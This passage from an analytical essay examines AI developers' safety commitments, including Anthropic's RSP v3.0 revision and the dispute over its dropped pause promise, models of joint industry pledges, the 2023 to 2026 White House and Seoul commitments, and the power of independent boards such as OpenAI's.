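The AI governance research organisation GovAI published an early assessment of these changes, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In it, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals were lax. Now it begins with weaker ones and promises to raise them only if its rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. In that case, the strong safeguards used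 to stay in place, but now they are only a recommendation.

The two remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the promised pause lasts at most about as long as its lead. Under the second, Anthropic will delay if its own protections are worse than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, so this promise doesn't apply if even one of them can't.

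Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it was better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, but it did not promise to delay while it did so. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, regards these promises as signals of intent that do little to solve the coordination problem. A company can rarely be sure how well its rivals protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are.

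Anthropic meant two new documents to replace the pressure that the threat of a pause had created. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but that it will publicly grade its own progress and try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. Missing a goal causes the company some embarrassment. Karnofsky thinks this can work if the goals are ambitious but achievable, because staff will work hard toward a goal they might reach, whereas they will argue about an impossible one.

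The Risk Reports go further than the safety documents that usually accompany a new model. In them, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than its public ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In that case, the board and the Trust must approve it too.

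As written, this is stricter than the 2024 footnote, which only required the board to consult the Trust. But the people who first judge whether marginal risk has played a "major role" are the same people who would otherwise have the final say.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise, and had been pushing to replace it since February 2025. He thinks that a company pausing alone would achieve little in the present political climate, and that it would look deluded and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company is more persuasive when it proposes a slowdown while it is ahead, just as a chess player can offer a draw more credibly when winning.

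His second argument is that the old thresholds distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. Declaring the next ones crossed could have meant pausing for years, so staff had a strong reason not to. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. That decision fits his argument, but it also fits a less flattering account, in which the company replaced its rules just as they were about to become burdensome. This threshold, though, called for a written case about misalignment and did not outright require a pause.

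Karnofsky's third argument is about evidence. The original plan assumed that a model would cross a recognisable threshold, early enough to prevent harm but late enough for a warning to persuade governments. The ASL-3 episode suggested otherwise, since Anthropic could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. A developer that pauses when it can no longer show that its model is safe may therefore wait years before it can show anyone else that the model is dangerous. Throughout that time, it would face all the disadvantages of pausing and probably attract few followers.

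Finally, he thinks rigid promises can force a company to do the wrong thing. He wants as much risk reduction as possible for a given commercial cost, and fears that costly rules with little safety benefit will discredit safety policies in general. He accepts that pausing alone might someday be right, and has written a private document about when it would be. But he doubts that anyone can write a dependable rule for this, because the decision depends partly on the politics of the time and what evidence people will find convincing.

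Karnofsky rejects the argument that Anthropic and its rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma and that abandoning the promise therefore throws away a chance to cooperate. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

If such a rival also preferred a race to a joint pause, the threat of mutual defection in the repeated game described earlier would no longer deter it. Suppose a trailing developer values a general race at 1 and a general pause at only 0.5, because a pause would freeze it in second place. With the temptation payoff still at 5, the δ needed for cooperation is (5 − 0.5)/(5 − 1) = 1.125. Since δ cannot exceed 1, that rival would not cooperate voluntarily however long it expected the game to last, and only outside pressure such as a law could stop it from racing. But Karnofsky does not name the companies he has in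 mind, and he accepts that their attitudes could change.

The argument from evidence is the most persuasive of the four, because it draws on an outcome the policy's designers did not expect. The argument about pausing alone is a weaker reason for removing the promise, since the 2024 escape clause already let Anthropic continue if a less careful rival caught up. Karnofsky concedes that waiting and then using the clause would not obviously have been wrong. Williams and Freund object that relying on the clause would have tempted Anthropic to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. But version 3.0 creates much the same temptation whenever Anthropic justifies a decision by marginal risk, and the main restraint is approval by the board and Trust.

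### The employees who called it binding

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* compiles these recollections and several employees' responses.

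In one public exchange, a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence in bold, and suggested that the critic had not read the document. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had been describing what the conditions were, not guaranteeing that they would stay the same. Habryka replied that the condition that turned out to matter was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea, which the RSP did not mention.

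Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks Habryka took Hubinger's comment out of context but accepts much of the wider complaint. Thomas wrote that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself among those responsible. Thomas's admission is stronger evidence than Habryka's memory of private conversations, because Thomas had no obvious reason to concede the point. Karnofsky cannot recall hearing such assurances and has asked for more specifics. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself was consistent, and Karnofsky's 2024 primer did suggest that early voluntary commitments might include escape clauses.

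Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz similarly holds that withdrawing even a soft promise has consequences, even when there is a good reason to do it. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly ignoring the policy later. But he says that from now on the company should say it is "intending" to do things, not "committed" to them.

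Mowshowitz also points out a difficulty with Karnofsky's position. The old policy had no fines or courts behind it, so it relied on people being angry if Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky treats the expectation of hard commitments as a problem with the old design. But if a company responds to that anger by making fewer commitments, the only available penalty discourages it from making promises rather than from breaking them.

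The impression of a binding promise also helped Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment but doubted that it had weakened regulation, since its purpose was to test rules that governments could later adopt.

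GovAI's reviewers, Williams and Freund, were more favourable overall. They disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because losing the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep, since they had already thought a pause unlikely, and they valued the new reports on internal models. But they worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and that Anthropic would still be assessing its own work. They also doubted that a report of unacceptable risk would alarm governments as much as a pause would. They thought Anthropic could have added unilateral promises that would burden it little, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also thought that a company that blames a collective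 action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

### The earlier dispute about pushing the frontier

This was the second such disappointment for some critics. Many people in AI safety had believed that Anthropic would keep up with the most advanced AI models without pushing the frontier and speeding up the race. Ruben Bloom, a member of the LessWrong team, recalls employees saying in 2022 that people should worry less about their working there because Anthropic had committed to this. The company later released models that Mowshowitz considers clearly at the frontier. People who complained were told that Anthropic had never made such a promise.

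This case is harder to judge than the RSP because, as Habryka acknowledges, most of the evidence is private. No published text defined "pushing the frontier", so an employee could sincerely believe that a release only kept pace while an outsider saw a broken promise. Mowshowitz allows that Anthropic may never have strictly promised not to push the frontier. But he complains that the company should have known people were choosing jobs and deciding whom to support based on the belief that it had, and that he saw no sign of anyone correcting them.

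The two disputes are connected. When Habryka asked employees about the frontier promise, they told him that the RSP, unlike any vague earlier assurance, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. The contrast with an unwritten promise made the written policy somewhat more credible, but Anthropic later changed that policy too.

### Revising a promise and breaking it

Anthropic seems not to have violated its own policy. The policy had allowed amendments since its first version, the board approved this change, and the company published it. None of these critics identified a model that Anthropic had trained or released in breach of the pause rule while it was in force. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said he did not consider the change a U-turn.

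Critics have a better argument than this suggests, because the 2023 text described ordinary amendments as mostly incremental and discussed a "substantial loosening" separately, under an emergency clause with its own conditions. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would not use the ordinary procedure to remove the commitment to pause. The wider escape clause of 2024 weakened that inference, but it still applied only if there was a dangerous competitor, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not arisen. Anthropic therefore used its general power of amendment to make a change that neither escape clause covered.

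Anthropic can also be judged on what it allowed people to believe. A landlord who assures a tenant that the rent is fixed breaks his word if he raises it, even if the lease allows increases. Anthropic's position is similar to the extent that its staff gave assurances firmer than the text and the company benefited from them. The timing also counts against Anthropic. Thomas says that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, yet the version published that May still called the RSP a public commitment. A company can't announce every internal proposal, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the changes only shortly before they appeared. But Anthropic could have told readers that the promise was under review.

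On this evidence, Anthropic revised its policy properly but broke a promise that some of its employees had made on its behalf. People who asked whether the policy was binding and were told it was have a stronger complaint than those who relied only on the document, which included notice that it could change.

The pause promise failed as a commitment device because Anthropic could cancel it on its own. Schelling's house buyer would have gained nothing from a bet that the buyer could cancel. Karnofsky disputes that the policy could be revised at any time, since changing it took a year of hard work. A year is a long time for a company whose leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. But the delay came from internal argument, and the policy did not guarantee it.

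A fixed notice period would have protected outsiders better. If Anthropic had to publish any loosening of its policy a year before it took effect, it could not use the change to avoid a threshold it expected to cross within that year, and employees and legislators would have time to respond. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. It also allows future changes to take effect on the day they are published, whereas the 2024 version required Anthropic to publish them beforehand.

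### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months. Some changes gave outsiders more power. In April it allowed the Trust to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. In July it promised to disclose each redaction in the public reports. Another July change reduced scrutiny inside the company. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now had to show them to at least 200 employees and give the rest of that group a lightly redacted version.

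The April revision made clear that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it chose. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), issued in July, the company wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. This wording indicates the company's attitude but does not bind it to anything.

Anthropic reported in April that it had met two Roadmap goals: launching its "moonshot" research projects on security, and completing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These goals were easier to meet than the old security standards, since launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, and outsiders cannot judge an internal report. However, Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

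The threshold for automated AI research was harder to settle. In February Anthropic defined it as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April it clarified that progress meant gains in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity. Under the July wording, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate that is plausibly due to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

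Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because improvements multiply. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Two years' progress in one year would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. That makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration, but a company could depend almost entirely on AI for its research without meeting the threshold.

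Under the old policy, crossing a comparable threshold would probably have required security against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought impossible without a pause. He expects the company to find it easier to be honest about risk now that being honest has milder consequences. But Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the new threshold, and the wording leaves much to its judgment.

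Under the new policy, crossing the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything, because both of its promises to delay also depend on what its competitors have. The company would have to obtain an outside review whenever a Risk Report covered a model past the threshold and the public version left out important information. Anthropic could declare the threshold met before it was clear that any existing model was "highly capable", because expected progress can count.

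## Pledges that competing companies make together

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay both depend on what its competitors do. One is a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if others make and keep the same promise. Companies can also make conditional commitments jointly, which lets each accept a burden it would refuse alone. In the joint pledges that AI companies have signed, the companies made the same promises, but no company's promise depended on whether the others kept theirs.

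### Why a matched promise costs less

Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B and is considering a three-month pause for safety work. If A pauses alone, its lead shrinks to one month. If B has to make the same pause when it reaches the same point, A gets its four-month lead back. Both lose three months of income but keep their places. For a company that expects most of the reward to go to whoever finishes first, losing its place would be the main drawback of pausing.

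The same is true in the testing game described earlier, where each developer gets 3 if both test and 1 if neither does. A developer that promises to test whatever its rival does risks getting 0. If it promises to test only when its rival does, it gets 3 if the rival complies and 1 if the rival refuses, so it risks nothing by making the offer. But once both have signed, each could still get 5 by secretly skipping the tests, so the pledge also needs a penalty for cheating, such as the bond described earlier.

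A pledge that binds a company only if others sign has to specify which others must sign. A long list is hard to complete. If each of six companies has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all six will agree only 53% of the time. With a short list, a company that stayed out may overtake the ones that signed.

Each company then needs prompt proof that the others are complying, because a company that cheats gains an advantage every week it goes unnoticed. Companies can easily check whether a rival has published a document, but it is much harder to check whether the rival has stopped training a model inside its own data centre.

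The agreement must also specify when a rival's cheating releases the others from their pledges. If suspicion alone releases them, the agreement is unlikely to last. Suppose a company has five rivals, and every quarter it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that any given rival is cheating. The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The wording of the release condition also determines what happens when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI's escape clause keeps its safeguards in place by default, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay leave it free to continue.

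### A race in which developers can sign a pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study whether such pledges could survive a race. In the model, two developers compete to dominate a market, each working either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c per round and moves a developer forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers share a small benefit b each round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that worked unsafely has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing all its gains.

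In one of the researchers' examples, safe work reduces the payoff by 1 a round, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the shared benefit is 4 a round, and the prize for completing 100 steps is 10,000. With a 50% risk of disaster, their formulas give the following average payoffs per round.

| A developer's strategy | If its rival is safe | If its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

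These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, like those in the testing game.

The dilemma arises only at intermediate levels of risk. Two developers who cut corners finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep the prize with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk, so they do better when s(1 − p) is greater than about 1. If s is 1.5, this is true when the risk is below a third, and the researchers accept that cutting corners is then best for everyone. When the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%, developers learn to work safely without any rules. Between a third and 78%, they cut corners even though they would all gain from safety.

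Han and colleagues then let the developers sign a pledge before the race, at a small cost. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. A developer that refuses can cut corners openly without punishment. If a developer signs and then cuts corners, either its rival or an outside institution, such as the European Union, slows it down.

This penalty comes quickly enough to change who wins. In one example, a cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 once its rival starts punishing it. Punishing also slows the rival, from 1 to 0.7, but the rival still finishes first. In another example, punishing reduces the punisher's own speed to zero. If an outside institution does the punishing instead, the honest developer does not have to slow down.

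The researchers simulated 100 developers to find out which behaviour would spread. Some sign and keep the pledge, with or without punishing cheats, and some sign intending to cheat. Others refuse to sign and work either safely or unsafely. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally try something at random. Pledges backed by either kind of sanction led to socially beneficial outcomes in every kind of short race the researchers considered. At intermediate risk, pledges produced significantly more safety than punishment alone. At low risk, where unsafe work benefits everyone in the model, pledges did not punish developers who took risks without signing, whereas a penalty on all unsafe work would have discouraged them.

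A race is "short" in this model when the final prize is far larger than anything the developers earn along the way. Someone with a short horizon sees AI in roughly this way, so the result is encouraging, especially because the developers in the model have no reputations to protect. But the result depends on several assumptions that a real AI race violates.

In the model, developers find out about a breach after one round and can immediately slow the cheater down. Real companies can hide what they do, and their rivals have no comparable way to slow them down. Competition law may also prevent companies from restraining one another. A government could stop a training run, but only if it knew about the breach and had the legal power to act.

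A 30% risk can count as acceptable in the model because a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If a disaster also did outsiders ten times as much harm as the prize is worth, then with the figures above, unsafe work would be best for society only if the risk were below about 3%. A company that openly refused to sign would also endanger those that had signed. The freedom to refuse is therefore a serious weakness of pledges when the risks are catastrophic, although Han and colleagues regard it as an advantage over regulation.

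Successful strategies spread in the model because developers copy them over many races, but the race to transformative AI may happen only once. Each developer in the model is also either safe or unsafe for a whole race, whereas real developers could keep a pledge until the end was near and then break it, as the students in the laboratory games did.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

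- have people attack their models to find dangers before release
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- report what their models can and cannot do
- research AI's risks to society
- use AI to address major social problems.

The July version's promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The September version compared new models with each company's own best, so it also covered companies well behind the frontier. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies were keeping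 them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

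The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, including Meta and Nvidia, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged just over 50%.

These figures measure disclosure, which isn't the same as compliance. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the companies that scored zero develop few models of their own, so the commitment hardly suits them. Apple had only five months between signing and the cutoff. On the other hand, a company could meet an indicator by publicly describing something it was already doing before it signed.

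The scores therefore cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, had the six highest scores, but they might have scored as high without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, for example six months after signing, and say which of those actions they would not have taken without the pledge. Until companies do this, their rivals cannot treat such a pledge as proof that it is safe to comply.

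### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies from several countries signed the next joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a safety framework explaining its approach.

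METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies in March 2025. France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu were among the signatories that missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft. It gave itself three months to finish, missed that deadline too, and published a final version in August. None of these companies faced a formal penalty, because the commitments did not include one.

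In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had released the model in March, labelled "experimental", without a model card, which usually summarises a model's tests and limitations. It published a card about three weeks later and a fuller report near the end of April. Google replied to the accusation that it was honouring its commitments.

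The lawmakers' complaint was reasonable, because safety information is most useful before the public starts using a model. But the Seoul signatories had promised transparency without agreeing on when to publish each model's results, so Google could claim to have kept its promise. The letter also came five months after the release, when embarrassment was the only penalty Google still faced.

### What happened in the chemical industry

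In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association launched a similar programme, Responsible Care, to restore public trust after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and safety, but faced no explicit sanctions for breaking them.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. One explanation is that these companies had the most to gain from the programme's good reputation and could benefit from it without changing much.

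The comparison is evidence against the idea that signing a pledge and spending time with other signatories will improve companies' behaviour when there is no penalty for breaking the pledge. It doesn't prove that Responsible Care made companies worse, because the companies that joined differed from those that stayed out.

King and Lenox could make this comparison because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined. Wang and colleagues had no such data. They scored only companies that had signed, using evidence those companies had chosen to publish.

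### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX.

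*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) quotes a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about the pledge at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that he then drafted it, and adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

Each company made four commitments, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

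1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in relation to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and prevent the models from hacking into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are working.
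4. Assign an independent committee of the board to oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball points out that nobody announced a way to enforce it and describes it as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only a start.

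The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the following deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
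| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying |

A company that misses one of these dates faces no stated penalty. Faisal (2026) confirms in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the new timetable did not add any. The government could complain publicly, or Congress could treat the failure as a reason to legislate, but neither has promised to do so. The last deadline is even weaker because the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could therefore miss that deadline and still claim to have kept its word.

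The dates improve the accord in one respect, because it is easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor than whether its controls are "robust". But the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish any work, so a company could hire one on time and learn nothing useful for months. The auditors' findings also go to each company's own board, and competitors would need to see at least some of them before they could rely on one another's compliance.

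The accord may still be useful if it leads companies to set up auditing arrangements that a later law could build on, but its demands are modest. Some signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to stop training or delay a release. Companies can easily agree to this without any assurance about what their rivals will do, but they need that assurance before making promises that could lose them the lead.

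### Proposals to slow down together

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for a more demanding arrangement in July 2026. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. If such tools let countries and companies check whether others had slowed down, they would address the hardest part of a conditional commitment.

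In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Several of them also proposed ways for outsiders to check on companies, as *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes. Amodei wanted companies to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with almost as much access as employees, who could verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments. OpenAI backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require such evaluators. In July Hassabis had suggested an American-led standards body modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers.

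Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. This is closest to the peer enforcement that Han and colleagues modelled, because rivals would see problems for themselves. But rivals would also have a motive to exaggerate those problems, and companies might refuse to let competitors examine their best models.

Seeing a problem also would not give the rivals power to act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She thinks they need agreed standards, ways to report failures to people outside the company, and a requirement that companies fix whatever the testers find.

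Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further towards legal requirements. It outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

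The proposed wait resembles the matched pause between developers A and B, but the law would bind both, so neither would have to trust the other. It would also bind any company that preferred to keep racing, which matters if Karnofsky is right that some rivals are not in a prisoner's dilemma. But an American law would not directly bind developers in China. Trump has shown little interest in an agreement that would bind them, and said in September that he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead.

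Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by burdening smaller competitors. Han and colleagues similarly warn that heavy regulation can leave a few large companies in control because start-ups struggle to comply.

Joint pledges can favor companies that are already ahead. An established company can afford assessments and audits more easily than a new one, and a matched pause is designed to preserve the leader's advantage. Removing that advantage would probably make the plan less likely to work, because a leader has little reason to accept a pause that would let others overtake it.

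However, the compulsory wait would first affect whichever company had the strongest model, and the government could block Anthropic's training as well as anyone else's. Amodei's interest in the plan is a reason to examine who would have to comply with each rule, but does not show that the rules would fail to reduce risk. Legislators could limit the harm to competition by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

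## Independent boards and trusts

Until a law binds every developer, a company that wants someone to be able to stop it must arrange that itself. Some frontier developers have given certain decisions to a board or trust whose members do not profit when the company moves faster. A director with a fixed fee and no shares, for example, has no financial incentive to let the company skip its tests.

For this to work, an independent body needs to hear about a danger before the company acts, usually from the managers it supervises. It also needs the power to appoint and dismiss the company's leaders, and preferably to stop a particular release, because a body that can only dismiss people has to put the whole company at risk over a single model. Its members must be able to hold out when staff, investors and business partners object, and the people they supervise must not be able to change the rules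 to remove their powers. The board committees promised in the White House accord would meet little more than the first of these needs.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Founders can most easily demand an independent board or trust before they take an investor's money. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI company, sold it to Google in 2014 on condition that Google set up an ethics board, whose members Google never named. They then spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. One idea was to use a legal form common among nonprofit groups, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

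Google had little reason to agree. It already owned DeepMind and paid for its research, and it had recently written off £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders could threaten to resign, but resigning would have left Google in sole charge of DeepMind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI had the legal independence that DeepMind lacked. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board kept control when OpenAI later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The directors had a duty to put the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity ahead of investors' interests. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat.

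On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

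By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research group to run, with jobs for colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to go there unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Altman was back four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors responsible for it were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). D'Angelo was the only one of them who kept a seat.

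A law firm later reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about AI safety. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made removal necessary. Toner has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts can both be right, because directors who cannot trust the chief executive lose their main source of information about safety, even if no particular danger prompts them to act.

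### Why legal authority was not enough

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI's value lay largely in people who were free to leave. Even if the directors had closed OpenAI, nearly all of its staff could have moved to Microsoft and continued much the same research at a company with no such board.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. A researcher who quits alone gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares, whereas 700 who leave together for a company with money and computers give up much less. OpenAI had kept the profit motive away from its directors, but they needed the cooperation of employees who also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors had been preparing to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

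The directors made matters worse by explaining so little. Staff had to either back a leader they knew or believe an accusation that came without details, and the directors' opponents had more time to organise each day the directors stayed silent.

A dispute over a dangerous model might go differently. Delaying one release is a much smaller sacrifice for employees than losing their chief executive, and many might support a board that showed them an alarming test result. A long pause would be harder to sustain, because employees would lose money while other companies were offering them jobs.

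### The conditions set by two attorneys general

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI gave up the original plan after both officials intervened, and they allowed a revised one in October 2025.

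The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it but appoints all its directors and can remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main conditions:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard investors' returns.
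- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors who do not also serve on the corporation's board.

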